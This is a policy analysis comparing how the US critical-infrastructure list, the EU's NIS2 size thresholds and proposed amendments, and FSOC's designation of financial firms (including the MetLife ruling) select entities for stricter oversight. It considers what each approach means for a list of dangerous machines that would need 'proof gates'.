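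One CISA adviser, who had two weeks to check dozens of entries, said the estimate of harm for every asset was "a total guess". CISA headquarters replied that advisers only had to confirm that each site was still operating as it had when it joined the list. If so, the yearly check did not test the estimates. The old capacity thresholds were cruder, but an official could check them with a phone call. Consequence thresholds in principle let DHS compare a dam with a bank, but many states could not work out the figures needed for the comparison.

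Of those GAO asked, nine of the 12 CISA advisers and all 10 infrastructure stakeholders questioned whether the programme was relevant or useful. The other three advisers made limited use of the list when planning visits, but they too doubted its accuracy. None of the officials from the four sectors' lead agencies used it regularly, and only one of the six state offices did. The sample is too small for the exact proportions to mean much, but the complaint is hard to dismiss because the people who run the list and the people it is meant to help both share it.

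A senior CISA official defended the programme, saying it had taught the agency a great deal about what would happen if particular assets failed. When a hurricane approaches, CISA staff search the list for sites in the storm's path so that regional staff can monitor them. But water-sector officials said the list was no help before a major hurricane in 2017, because a listed hospital might depend on an unlisted water system and would have to evacuate if the water failed.

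A senior CISA official told GAO that the programme no longer found important assets that the agency did not already know about, and that the time would be better spent on other work. But CISA felt unable to change much, because the law requires the list and FEMA's formula uses it. Putting a gate list into statute would protect it from a change of president, but could also keep it in place after its users had stopped finding it useful.

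### Many small failures at once

Twenty of the 25 stakeholders GAO interviewed in 2022 named cyberattacks among the most common threats they faced. The programme's criteria accounted for a single cyber incident, but not for one that spread from system to system or lasted a long time.

CISA officials gave the example of a large transformer, which changes the voltage on the transmission grid. Operators design the grid to cope with losing one, so a single transformer may fall below every threshold. If many transformers have the same weakness, an attacker could disable them together and cause a regional or national emergency.

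A threshold applied to each asset separately can miss larger combined losses, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the threshold is a loss of $1 billion. A country has five power stations, each of which would cost $1.5 billion to lose. It also has 400 transformers that run the same control software, and losing one would cost $20 million. The list would contain the five power stations and no transformers. But an attacker who found a flaw in the software and disabled 100 transformers would cause $2 billion of damage (100 × $20 million), more than the loss of any power station on the list. The true cost would probably be higher, because $20 million is the cost of losing one transformer when its neighbours still work and can take over the load.

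A better test would multiply the harm from one device by the number of devices that a single attack could reach. On these figures, transformers would belong on the list if at least 50 of them shared a flaw. Gating only the biggest few would achieve little. To keep the worst case below $1 billion, a law would have to require gates on at least 351 transformers, leaving no more than 49 without them. The gates would also need to include more than one model, since a fault in a model fitted to every transformer could stop them all.

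DHS already had a partial answer. In 2008, Hurricanes Gustav and Ike damaged a group of refineries and disrupted national supplies of certain petrochemicals. DHS then let states nominate clusters, which are groups of sites that fall below the thresholds individually but would pass them if one event disrupted them all. DHS documents listed common cyber vulnerabilities as one way sites might be linked.

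Whoever nominates a cluster has to know in advance which sites share a weakness. A state official can see which refineries are on the same stretch of coast, but is much less likely to know what software runs in the transformers of thirty other states. The lead agency for energy might find out if manufacturers and owners told it. In 2022, thirteen years after DHS introduced clusters, CISA officials still said that the nomination process did not capture attacks of this kind.

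### The programme since 2022

GAO recommended that CISA get information from more states and make the list reflect current threats. CISA sent its nomination materials to every state and territory, held calls to explain the programme and planned a simple way for states to confirm that none of their listed assets had closed. By March 2024 it had reviewed its thresholds and decided to keep them. Its guidance for fiscal 2025 includes cyber-driven events among the scenarios nominators can use. GAO has closed both recommendations as implemented.

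That verdict seems generous. GAO's notes describe CISA's efforts to reach the states but not how many responded. A state can now build a nomination around a cyberattack, but the asset or cluster still has to pass the thresholds that CISA officials had told GAO were a poor fit for such attacks. The latest count in a March 2026 Congressional Research Service review was still the one from May 2021. The review also described the Trump administration's plan to give states more responsibility for protecting infrastructure, though many of the state offices that would take on this work had not sent CISA an update in years.

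### Secret lists

The list is classified because it names the places where an attack would do the most harm, and so would save an attacker a lot of research. Secrecy also has drawbacks, which would be greater for a list that imposed duties.

One drawback is that owners cannot see the thresholds and have no procedure for contesting their entries. State offices and lead agencies can ask DHS to reconsider a decision or remove an asset, and officials from three of the six state offices in the 2022 review said the list included assets that were not critical to their states. These limits on owners do little harm while a listing carries no obligations. But if a listing required a gate, owners would have to be told, and an owner facing that expense should be able to argue that DHS has overestimated the danger.

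Outsiders also cannot check how DHS set the thresholds, and by 2013 DHS itself could not explain it. Officials told GAO that an assistant secretary had chosen the original Level 1 figures at his discretion. The records were lost during a change of computer systems in 2012, and staff who might have remembered had left. DHS later commissioned an outside review of its approach, as GAO had recommended.

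The 2007 law gives Congress some oversight of the list by requiring DHS to report on it every year to one committee in each chamber. DHS had prepared reports for fiscal 2008 to 2011 but had no record of delivering any of them, and staff of the two committees could not find them.

Some of the secrecy had little to do with hiding targets. In 2013 even the exact number of entries was "for official use only", yet GAO published it in 2022. In 2025 DHS closed the public version of another infrastructure database. The Congressional Research Service reported concerns that this would make it harder for people outside the federal government to get data they needed in emergencies.

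A gate list of device types could avoid most of these problems. The government could publish the types and thresholds, and keep secret only the register of where the machines are. The 2004 refinery rule was similarly open, since any owner could compare a plant's capacity with the threshold of 225,000 barrels a day. Attackers could use the published list to see which kinds of machine had no gates, and they might look for machines just below a threshold. They could probably learn much of this anyway by buying a machine and opening it.

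## Setting the bar by size: the EU's essential and important entities

US state officials struggled to estimate how much harm the loss of a single site would do. The European Union mostly avoids that calculation. Its main cybersecurity law for critical sectors, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, lists companies that meet a size threshold based on staff, turnover or balance sheet. A directive binds governments, so each of the 27 member states has to turn it into national law, which many did late.

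NIS2 replaced a 2016 directive that let each member state choose its own operators of essential services. The states chose very differently and imposed different duties, so companies working across borders faced conflicting requirements, and weak security in one country could endanger others. In the preamble to NIS2, the European Parliament and Council say they wanted a "uniform criterion" to end these differences and give companies legal certainty. These are good reasons for a simple rule, but they are unrelated to how dangerous a company's machines are.

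### How a company finds its class

NIS2 sorts organisations into essential entities and important entities, and supervises the essential ones more strictly. A company can work out where it belongs in four steps:

1. Find the company's activity in the annexes. Annex I has eleven "sectors of high criticality": energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, IT services for businesses, public administration and space. Annex II has seven "other critical sectors": post, waste management, chemicals, food, certain kinds of manufacturing, online platforms and research. A company whose activity is in neither annex is normally outside NIS2.
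2. Apply the size test. Small companies are normally outside too.
3. Check the exceptions. Some organisations are inside NIS2 at any size because of the service they provide or the harm their failure could do.
4. Read off the class. Without an exception, it depends only on the annex and the company's size.

| Size | Staff and finances | Activity in Annex I | Activity in Annex II |
|---|---|---|---|
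| Small | Fewer than 50 staff, and either turnover or balance sheet no higher than €10 million | Outside | Outside |
| Medium | Too big to be small, but fewer than 250 staff, and either turnover up to €50 million or balance sheet up to €43 million | Important | Important |
| Large | Anything bigger | Essential | Important |

The figures come from a 2003 European Commission recommendation that defines small and medium-sized enterprises for many EU purposes. A company has to stay within the staff limit but only one of the two financial limits. For example, a firm with 30 staff, a turnover of €12 million and a balance sheet of €8 million is still small. If its balance sheet also rose above €10 million, it would become medium-sized and NIS2 would apply.

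Companies in the same group normally add their figures together, so an owner can't avoid NIS2 just by splitting a business into small companies. A member state may count a subsidiary on its own if it is independent enough, for instance if it runs its own networks. NIS2 also drops a rule in the 2003 recommendation that a company generally can't count as small if public bodies control a quarter or more of it. A town's waterworks with 30 staff can therefore count as small, which puts it outside NIS2 unless an exception applies.

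Several exceptions depend only on the type of service. Regardless of size, NIS2 covers public telecoms providers, central government bodies and trust service providers, which supply services such as electronic signatures. It also covers the registries for internet domains such as .fr, and providers of the domain name system (DNS), which translates web addresses into numerical ones. Most of these are essential entities even if they are tiny, though a small telecoms provider is normally classed as an important entity.

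Each member state has to keep a list of its essential and important entities and review it at least every two years. Companies supply their name, contact details, sector, the countries where they provide services and the ranges of internet addresses they use, and they have two weeks to report any change. The internet addresses are the closest the list comes to a record of equipment, so an inspector could use the list to find a water company but not its dosing pump.

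### What the class changes

Both classes have to manage cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents. They differ mainly in when the authorities can check on them. The authorities can carry out random checks on an essential entity and audit it regularly, even if nothing seems wrong. They act against an important entity only after receiving evidence or an indication that it is breaking the rules. They then have most of the same powers, including site visits, audits and binding orders.

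If an essential entity still ignores an order after a final deadline, the authorities can seek to have its licence temporarily suspended or its chief executive temporarily banned from holding a management role. NIS2 doesn't provide for either step against an important entity.

The fines differ less. Member states must set the maximum fine for an essential entity to at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For an important entity, the maximum must be at least €7 million or 1.4%, whichever is higher. Both percentages exceed the fixed sums once turnover passes €500 million, so the required minimum for important entities is always 70% of that for essential ones. A company with a turnover of €1 billion would face a maximum fine of at least €20 million as an essential entity and €14 million as an important one.

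For a gate list, inspection matters more than the size of the fine. Dickson argued that someone has to keep checking that a machine still matches its proof. Inspectors who wait for signs of trouble would do this badly, because a gate that someone has bypassed may give no sign until a harmful command goes through.

### The exceptions closest to a test of danger

NIS2 also lets governments bring in a particular company of any size, and make it essential or important, on any of these grounds:

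- It is the country's only provider of a service that is essential to critical social or economic activities.
- Disruption of its service could significantly affect public safety, public security or public health.
- Disruption could create a significant systemic risk, meaning that the trouble could spread, especially across borders.
- It has particular importance, nationally or regionally, for its own sector or for others that depend on it.

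A government could use the public-health ground to include the 30-person waterworks. It could also promote a large Annex II company from important to essential on any of the four grounds. But the grounds apply only to activities already listed in the annexes, so a government cannot use them to add a kind of business that the drafters left out.

Like the American definition of critical infrastructure, these grounds are mostly about the harm from losing a service. Even the public-health ground covers only the danger that follows when a service is disrupted. The directive defines security more broadly, to include protecting the "integrity" of data and services, so a waterworks covered by NIS2 has to guard against an intruder who changes the dose of lye. NIS2 therefore requires listed companies to protect themselves against misuse, but the risk of misuse is not a separate reason to list a company.

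A government might reasonably argue that poisoned water is a disruption of the water supply. The argument is much weaker for a DNA synthesiser that makes part of a virus, because the machine would be doing what its operator asked.

The grounds also have no numerical thresholds. One government may call an effect on public health "significant" when another would not, so the exceptions can bring back some of the national differences that the size threshold was supposed to remove.

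### Defence and national security

NIS2 does not apply to public bodies that work in national security, public security, defence or law enforcement, which according to the preamble means bodies that work predominantly in those areas. Member states may also exempt private companies from the security and reporting duties for their work in these fields, or for services they provide only to the excluded public bodies. Supervision then stops for that work too. NIS2 covers nuclear power stations, but a government can treat some of their activities as a matter of national security.

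The EU has limited powers over national defence, so this exclusion was probably unavoidable, but copying it would leave a serious gap in a gate list. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and also want gates on military drones. A list with the same exclusion would omit many of these systems without considering how dangerous they are.

### A companion list based on disruption

The EU adopted a second directive on the same day as NIS2, and it selects organisations by the harm their failure would do. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2022), known as the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, covers physical security and other threats outside cybersecurity. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities. Springlex's *Article 6 Identification of critical entities*, a reprint of the provision, lists three conditions. The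 organisation must provide an essential service, it must operate and have its critical infrastructure in the country, and an incident would need to have "significant disruptive effects".

To judge those effects, governments weigh several factors set out in Springlex's *Article 7 Significant disruptive effect*. They include:

- how many users rely on the service
- how far other sectors depend on it
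- how severe and long-lasting the effects would be for the economy, the environment, public safety or health
- the organisation's market share.

This resembles the American prioritisation programme but has no common thresholds for deaths or economic loss. Governments also choose from a narrower range of activities than under NIS2, and chemicals are not included. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, reported that negotiators had added certain food businesses to the directive, along with an option to exclude organisations working in defence and security.

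An entity identified as critical under the companion directive automatically becomes an essential entity under NIS2, whatever its size. This rule can bring in a company below the size threshold if its service is vital, but not one whose service isn't vital, even if its machines could be used to kill people.

### The January 2026 proposal

On 20 January 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed changing several of these rules. Its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would make the list less strict for some companies and extend it to others. The proposal is part of a drive to cut companies' administrative costs by 25%, and those of small and medium-sized companies by 35%.

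The largest change is a new class, the small mid-cap. The law firm Freshfields' *EU cybersecurity package* gives the limits as fewer than 750 staff and either turnover up to €150 million or a balance sheet up to €129 million. Small mid-caps with an Annex I activity would normally drop from essential to important. The Commission expects about 22,500 companies to benefit. For example, an electricity distributor with 700 staff and a turnover of €140 million would no longer face routine audits. The minimum size for entering NIS2 would stay the same for most companies, but DNS providers would lose their special treatment and small ones would leave the list.

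The new ceiling may rise. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026) sets out a wider definition of a small mid-cap, which negotiators agreed on in June 2026 for a separate package of laws. It allows up to 999 staff and either a turnover of up to €200 million or a balance sheet of up to €172 million. The NIS2 proposal still refers to the narrower definition, which the Commission recommended in 2025. If the EU adopted the wider one for NIS2, an electricity distributor with 900 staff could also be classed as important rather than essential.

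The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Directive* (2026) would exclude electricity producers with a total generating capacity of 1 megawatt (MW) or less. The German technology news site heise online's *Cybersecurity* describes a dispute over whether even small solar installations can bring their owners into NIS2. The Commission's explanation mentions both the loss of generating capacity and "external control" of it, which is a form of misuse. An owner can check generating capacity as easily as headcount, and it is a property of the equipment.

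However, a producer above 1 MW would still have to meet the ordinary size test. A company with four staff, a turnover of €2 million and a 30 MW solar park would count as small and stay outside NIS2 unless a government made an exception. A hundred such companies would control 3,000 MW, roughly the capacity of three large nuclear reactors. If the same remote-control software ran all their parks, an attacker might be able to shut them down together, much like the transformers that fell below the American thresholds.

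The proposal would also add operators of submarine data cables, including the landing stations and the land routes that connect to them. NIS2 already covers most of these operators as telecoms or cloud companies, but some run private networks or lease their cables to others. The new entry has no exemption from the size test, so a very small cable operator could still fall outside NIS2. Providers of the EU's digital identity wallets would become essential at any size, as would owners and operators of "strategic dual-use infrastructure", a category from a proposed law on moving military equipment across the EU.

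NIS2 currently lets member states set stricter security rules than the directive requires. Under the proposal, they could no longer add their own rules for a type of company once the Commission had adopted detailed technical rules for it. A member state that wanted waterworks to fit proof gates might then have to persuade the Commission to require them across the EU, or find a legal basis outside NIS2.

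None of this is law yet, because the Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text. According to the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2026), national officials were due to start reviewing the NIS2 changes at the end of May, and Ireland planned to continue the work when it took over the Council's presidency. Markéta Gregorová, a Green politician, is leading the work in Parliament. The legislative tracker BILL's *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures* shows the proposal at Parliament's first reading, with its last activity on 9 June 2026. The position announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October concerns a separate proposal on data protection and the reporting of cyberattacks.

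### Three companies under the rules

Three invented companies show how the rules work. The first makes DNA synthesisers and has 40 staff and a turnover of €8 million. The second is a chemical plant that makes chlorine and buys all its electricity, with 600 staff and a turnover of €120 million. The third is a supermarket chain with 5,000 staff that also runs an industrial bakery and a wholesale business.

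| Company | Current rules | Proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesiser maker | Outside | Outside |
| Chemical plant | Important | Important |
| Supermarket chain without solar panels | Important | Important |
| Supermarket chain with 5 MW of solar panels | Probably essential | Essential |

**The synthesiser maker** probably belongs in Annex II, as a manufacturer of electronic equipment or machinery, but it is too small for NIS2 to apply. The exceptions to the size threshold are unlikely to bring it in, since a disruption of its business would mainly delay some research. If its turnover rose to €15 million and its balance sheet to €12 million, it would become an important entity, even with the same staff and the same machines.

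Even then, its NIS2 duties would concern its own computer systems. Those are worth protecting, because an intruder might use them to send malicious software to every synthesiser the company had sold. But the synthesisers would be in customers' laboratories. A duty to build gates into new machines would fit better in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's separate law on the security of digital products.

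**The chemical plant** is large, but chemicals are in Annex II, so it is only an important entity. It would remain one under the proposal, because the small mid-cap rule changes the class of Annex I companies only. The Commission also wants to narrow the chemicals entry to certain companies with registration or notification duties under the EU's main chemicals law. The plant would have to register its chlorine, so it would stay on the list. A company that only stored and sold the same chlorine would drop off the list, even though an open valve on its tanks could be just as deadly.

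A government could reclassify the plant as essential if it were the country's only supplier of chlorine for drinking water. It would do so because waterworks need chlorine, not because chlorine is poisonous.

**The supermarket chain** is an important entity because Annex II includes food businesses engaged in wholesale distribution and industrial production. A chain that only ran shops would not fit that entry. If the chain put 100 kilowatts of solar panels on the roof of each of its 50 shops, the whole chain would, on a literal reading, become an essential entity, because Annex I includes electricity producers and EU electricity law defines a producer as anyone who generates electricity. Annex I excludes drinking-water distributors for whom water is a minor part of the business, but it has no such exclusion for electricity.

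The 1 MW threshold would not change this, because the Commission would add up all the chain's panels, and 50 shops with 0.1 MW each make 5 MW. If only nine shops had panels, the total would be 0.9 MW and the chain would again be an important entity.

A supermarket with solar panels would therefore get the strictest supervision, a chlorine plant would get lighter supervision, and a company that makes DNA synthesisers would get none. This is nearly the reverse of how they would rank by the harm someone could do by misusing their products or equipment.

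### The argument over size

The best argument for a size threshold is that people can apply it. A company's accountant can do so in minutes, and an official can check the result against the company's accounts. Nobody has to construct a scenario or estimate how many people would die. The government can also publish the threshold without helping attackers choose a target. A company has little room to argue about how many people it employs, although companies can still lobby to change the threshold. Eurosmart (2026), a trade association for the digital-security industry, supports the new small mid-cap class.

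A company's size is also somewhat related to how much harm its failure would cause. A large electricity company usually serves more people than a small one, so its failure is likely to matter more. It can probably also afford more security staff. A list of larger companies in critical sectors is a reasonable starting point if the aim is to keep services running.

NIS2 sets numerical size thresholds, but the Commission says the directive's scope has been hard to interpret and wants to clarify the entries for healthcare, electricity, hydrogen and chemicals. The difficulty is in deciding whether a company's activity belongs in an annex. A gate list that described devices loosely would have the same problem, even if its threshold were clear.

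The case against a size threshold is much stronger when the danger is misuse. A small company can own a machine as dangerous as a large company's, and attackers can pick whichever is less protected. Headcount can also fall as the risk grows. If a waterworks with 55 staff and a turnover of €8 million automated its controls and cut its staff to 45, it would fall below the threshold just as computers took over more of its decisions about lye.

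A company's size changes for reasons that have little to do with risk. According to the Council's text on small mid-caps, about a fifth of these companies were small or medium-sized three years earlier, and small mid-caps are prominent in energy, electronics, aerospace and defence. A growing company in one of these industries could move to another class while using the same equipment.

EU lawmakers have not relied on size alone. In 2022 they made exceptions for telecoms and internet domains, and the Commission now proposes more for identity wallets and dual-use infrastructure. A proof-gating list that started from company size would probably need an exception for almost every machine its drafters were worried about.

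An owner's size might still help lawmakers decide how to introduce a gate requirement. A law could cover every device of a listed type but give small owners a grant or more time to comply. Grants would be safer, because a longer deadline would leave small owners' machines without gates after large companies had fitted theirs.

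## Naming single firms: systemically important financial institutions

The EU's size threshold covers thousands of companies without individual review. Financial regulators have also tried naming the individual firms whose failure could endanger the financial system. Such a firm, called a systemically important financial institution (SIFI), comes under closer supervision and usually has to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first.

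Regulators name SIFIs in two ways. In the United States, a council of regulators chooses firms outside banking case by case. It has named four firms, and all four have since come off its list. Regulators score the world's largest banks each year using an international formula. They still name 29 banks this way, but banks have learned to lower their scores.

### How the US names a firm

In September 2008 the US government rescued AIG, an insurance group that the Federal Reserve did not supervise. Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC). The Treasury secretary chairs it, and most of its other voting members run federal financial regulators. Under section 113 of the act, FSOC can designate a nonbank financial company, which puts the company under the Federal Reserve's supervision and stricter financial rules.

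According to FSOC's notice in the Federal Register (2026), designating a firm requires the votes of at least two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the chair. With all ten voting seats filled, that means seven votes. The Treasury secretary chairs the council and so can block any designation alone. If the list of systems that need proof-gating were decided the same way, it would depend heavily on one politician.

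The act allows FSOC to designate a company if "material financial distress" at the company could threaten US financial stability, or if the nature, scale or mix of its activities could do so even when the company is healthy. The second ground is closer to harm from misuse, but FSOC used only the first.

In 2012 FSOC published figures for deciding which companies to examine. A company went on to closer review if it had at least $50 billion in assets and also met any one of these tests:

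- at least $30 billion of credit default swaps written on it (contracts that pay out if the company fails to repay its debts)
- at least $3.5 billion of liabilities from derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate
- at least $20 billion of debt
- assets at least 15 times its equity
- debt due within a year equal to at least 10% of its assets.

An insurer with $60 billion in assets and $22 billion of debt would therefore get a closer look. One with $45 billion in assets normally would not, however much it had borrowed, although FSOC kept the right to examine companies below the thresholds. FSOC used the thresholds only to choose which companies to examine. It then studied public and regulatory information about the company, asked the company for more, and used its judgement, rather than a numerical cutoff, to decide whether to designate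 it.

### Four firms named and four removed

| Firm | Business | Designated | Removed | How it came off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | Lending arm of General Electric | July 2013 | June 2016 | FSOC vote |
| AIG | Insurance | July 2013 | September 2017 | FSOC vote |
| Prudential | Insurance | September 2013 | October 2018 | FSOC vote |
| MetLife | Life insurance | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court order |

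GE Capital got off the list after it sold more than half its assets and came to rely much less on short-term borrowing. FSOC agreed that its failure would no longer threaten the financial system. General Electric also had commercial reasons to sell, but designation ought to work this way, with the regulator removing the label once the firm has removed the danger. A gate law could do the same by taking owners off the list if they scrap a listed machine or alter it so that it can no longer carry out the dangerous command.

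AIG had also shrunk since the crisis. Prudential's case is harder to explain by size, because its assets had grown since 2013. FSOC's view of the danger had changed more than the company had. The administration, which appoints most of FSOC's members, had also changed.

### What MetLife won in court

MetLife, the biggest life insurer in the United States, sued FSOC in January 2015. According to Courthouse News, MetLife complained that FSOC had relied on "unsupported guesswork", fixated on the company's size and judged an insurer by standards meant for banks. The US Chamber of Commerce filed a brief supporting MetLife, which it describes in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. FSOC replied in its own brief that it had properly used its discretion in weighing the factors in the act.

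On 30 March 2016 the judge, Rosemary Collyer, cancelled the designation. Her two-page order, *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2016), upheld only some of MetLife's claims. Her longer opinion, *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016), came out a week later and gave the reasons. Collyer found that FSOC had refused to consider cost and had departed from two of its own published standards, the first of which concerned the likelihood of distress.

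**Likelihood.** FSOC's 2012 guidance sorted its factors into two groups. Size, links to other firms and the lack of substitutes showed how much damage a company's distress would do. Borrowing, reliance on short-term funds and existing supervision showed how vulnerable the company was to distress. With MetLife, FSOC assumed the distress and assessed its effects. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016), the judge held that FSOC should have analysed MetLife's vulnerability.

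FSOC had a sensible reason to start by assuming distress. Financial companies often fail unexpectedly, and a regulator that waits until failure looks likely may act too late. But FSOC had told companies that it would look at their vulnerability, and it did not.

A regulator ordering a firm to install gates would find likelihood even harder to estimate. There are records of how insurers fail, but nobody has a useful record of how often terrorists or AI systems take over DNA synthesisers. A regulator that promised to estimate the probability of misuse at each firm would probably lose the first time a firm sued. It would do better to promise to assess things an inspector can check, such as whether anyone outside the building can send the machine a command and how many people hold the password.

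FSOC also departed from the 2012 guidance on what counts as a threat to financial stability. The guidance required damage severe enough to hurt the wider economy. FSOC added up what other firms had at stake in MetLife without estimating how much they would lose, or whether the losses would be enough to do that kind of damage.

An agency is free to change its mind, but the judge faulted FSOC for denying that it had. American Banker's *Damning Ruling Against FSOC Could Cripple Council* quotes the judge: "FSOC insists that it changed nothing. But clearly it did so." A regulator could easily make the same mistake with gates. Its guidance might say that it will list a machine if misuse could kill 100 people, and it might then list a chlorine plant because 5,000 people live nearby. That measures how many people are near the danger, not how many would die. The regulator would need either to model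 how the gas spreads or to change its guidance openly to use the number of neighbours.

FSOC had not weighed what designation would cost MetLife. As Dechert's *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC* summarises the ruling, a regulator that ignores cost can't know whether it is doing more harm than good, so it can't know whether its decision is reasonable. But the Federal Reserve writes the rules for designated firms, so FSOC may have to estimate the cost of rules that have not been written yet.

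A gate regulator could avoid that difficulty by writing the safety rule and choosing the hardware before it names anyone. It would still have to compare a known cost with an unknown probability, but it could calculate how much the gates would have to reduce the risk to justify their cost. Suppose gates on a chemical plant would cost $2 million and a malicious release of gas would do $5 billion of damage. The gates are worth buying if they reduce the chance of a release over their lifetime by more than 1 in 2,500. A court might accept that a reduction of this size is plausible even if nobody knows the exact chance. The cost would also have to include the harm done when a gate wrongly blocks a command.

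The government appealed, but dropped the appeal in January 2018 after the change of administration. The ruling therefore remains one trial judge's decision, which other courts need not follow. It has still had a large influence on FSOC, which adopted two of the ruling's requirements, on likelihood and cost, in its 2019 guidance.

A law that listed types of device would avoid much of this trouble. Congress does not have to show a court that it followed its own guidance, and the regulator would not have to argue about each company separately. But if the law let the regulator add new types, each addition could lead to a lawsuit like MetLife's.

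### Guidance that changes with the president

FSOC has rewritten its guidance twice since 2012 and proposed a third rewrite in March 2026. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes that the rewrites have followed changes of administration.

| Guidance | Where FSOC starts | Cost-benefit test | Likelihood of distress | Damage that counts as a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Individual companies | No | Disputed in the MetLife case | Significant damage to the wider economy |
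| 2019 | Activities | Yes | Yes | Severe damage to the wider economy |
| 2023 | Either | No | No | Substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support the economy |
| 2026 proposal | Activities | Yes | Yes | Severe damage to the wider economy |

Starting with activities means looking for risky products or practices across the whole market before looking at any single company. Under the 2026 proposal, FSOC would normally go through these steps:

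1. Staff watch the markets for products, activities or practices that could cause significant damage to the economy.
2. FSOC asks the existing regulators to deal with the problem. It can write to an agency and request a reply by a set date, or publish recommendations, which are not binding.
3. If that fails, FSOC makes a preliminary review of one or more companies.
4. It identifies steps that the company or its regulators could take to remove the threat, and generally expects them to deal with it within 180 days.
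5. If the threat remains, FSOC can vote to begin an in-depth review, which includes the likelihood of distress and the cost-benefit test.
6. FSOC proposes a designation, the company can ask for a hearing, and the members take a final vote.

Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the effect as lengthening and narrowing the path to designation. FSOC does not seem to expect many companies to go through the process. In its notice, it estimates the paperwork for only one company and 20 hours of reporting a year.

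Supporters of this approach object mainly to singling firms out. A designated company pays for extra supervision that a rival selling the same product avoids, so business may move to the rival. FSOC argues that a rule for the whole activity prevents this. The Investment Company Institute (ICI), which represents investment funds, welcomed the proposal in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026). It also called on the Senate to pass the FSOC Improvement Act, which would write into law a similar preference for remedies other than designation. ICI's members could face designation under looser guidance.

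Critics say that the extra steps would stop FSOC from acting in time. When FSOC first proposed them in 2019, two former Federal Reserve chairs, Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen, and two former Treasury secretaries, Timothy Geithner and Jack Lew, warned that the changes would make it impossible to prevent risk from building up in large firms outside banking. As Treasury secretary in 2023, Yellen said that by some estimates a designation under the 2019 guidance could take six years. FSOC concedes part of the point in its notice, where it lists as the main drawback of the 2026 proposal that starting with activities and weighing costs "may delay efforts to address a potential threat".

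FSOC named no firms under either the demanding 2019 guidance or the easier 2023 guidance, so the procedural hurdles can't have been the only obstacle. After losing to MetLife and releasing the other three firms, FSOC's members may have been reluctant to start another fight.

The argument about rivals is even stronger for proof gates, because attackers can move to an unlisted laboratory. A rule for the whole activity avoids this problem. However, FSOC can compel supervision of a company but can only recommend action on an activity. A gate law would need to bind everyone who carries out the activity.

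The 180-day step is harder to copy because financial weaknesses may take years to cause a crisis, while an attacker with a stolen password may act at any time. Giving an owner time to fix the problem is still fair and often cheaper, since a waterworks might remove most of the danger in an afternoon by disconnecting its dosing pump from the internet. A gate regulator would probably want the power to order a temporary measure, such as disconnection, during the 180 days.

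The proposal would move FSOC a little towards counting misuse by defining a risk as an "event, act, or development", which FSOC explains in its notice includes deliberate acts by governments and others. But FSOC would also consider whether regulation itself holds back economic growth and so endangers stability, which gives opponents of any new designation an extra argument.

FSOC maintains that its guidance is not binding, but the MetLife case shows that a court may hold FSOC to what it has published. The proposal would also make it harder for future members to change FSOC's methods for analysing risk. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that these methods are currently in a separate document, which FSOC can change without consulting anyone. The proposal would move them into the main guidance, and a 2019 rule requires FSOC to seek public comment before amending that guidance.

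The proposal was still not final on 15 July, when FSOC's members heard a summary of the public comments and planned to keep working on the text, according to the US Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). They met again on 29 September, and Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring* (2026) lists votes on the budget and the previous minutes, but none on the guidance.

### The committee that did not meet

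FSOC has a committee for considering, making and reviewing designations. Its charter requires it to meet every quarter. CIGFO, a group of inspectors general (the internal watchdogs of federal agencies), found that the committee did not meet once between December 2019 and July 2024, missing about 18 meetings. CIGFO's July 2026 report, *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies*, calls this a "matter of concern".

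FSOC said that no company had been identified or selected for designation, so its designations committee had nothing to discuss. Two other committees met regularly and were watching for threats to the financial system. The member agencies told the auditors that FSOC could do its job without the designations committee. The auditors accepted this and suggested changing the charter so that the committee has to meet only when a company is under in-depth review.

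The explanation is partly reasonable, since a meeting with an empty agenda would not have made anyone safer. But the suggested change would also remove the only scheduled occasion when the officials responsible for designations have to ask whether any company belongs on the list. If the other committees overlooked a company, nothing in the new charter would prompt this committee to notice.

The audit had a similar problem. The inspectors general set up their working group in March 2024, partly to judge whether the 2023 guidance was good enough to deal with threats. By the time they reported, FSOC had proposed replacing that guidance, so they declined to judge it.

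A duty to publish at each review could guard a gate regulator against this kind of drift. Even a statement that the regulator had considered five new kinds of machine and listed none would let outsiders ask why.

### Scoring the global banks

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, publishes a yearly list of global systemically important banks. According to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), the list dates back to November 2011 and uses a method from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of bank supervisors from many countries. The method combines thirteen indicators in five categories, each weighted at 20%.

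| Category | Indicators and their weights |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, 20% |
| Links to other financial firms | Assets, liabilities and securities issued, 6.67% each |
| Lack of substitutes | Assets held for clients and payments handled, 6.67% each; securities underwritten and trading volume, 3.33% each |
| Complexity | Derivatives traded outside exchanges, hard-to-value assets, and securities held for trading or sale, 6.67% each |
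| Activity across borders | Foreign claims and foreign liabilities, 10% each |

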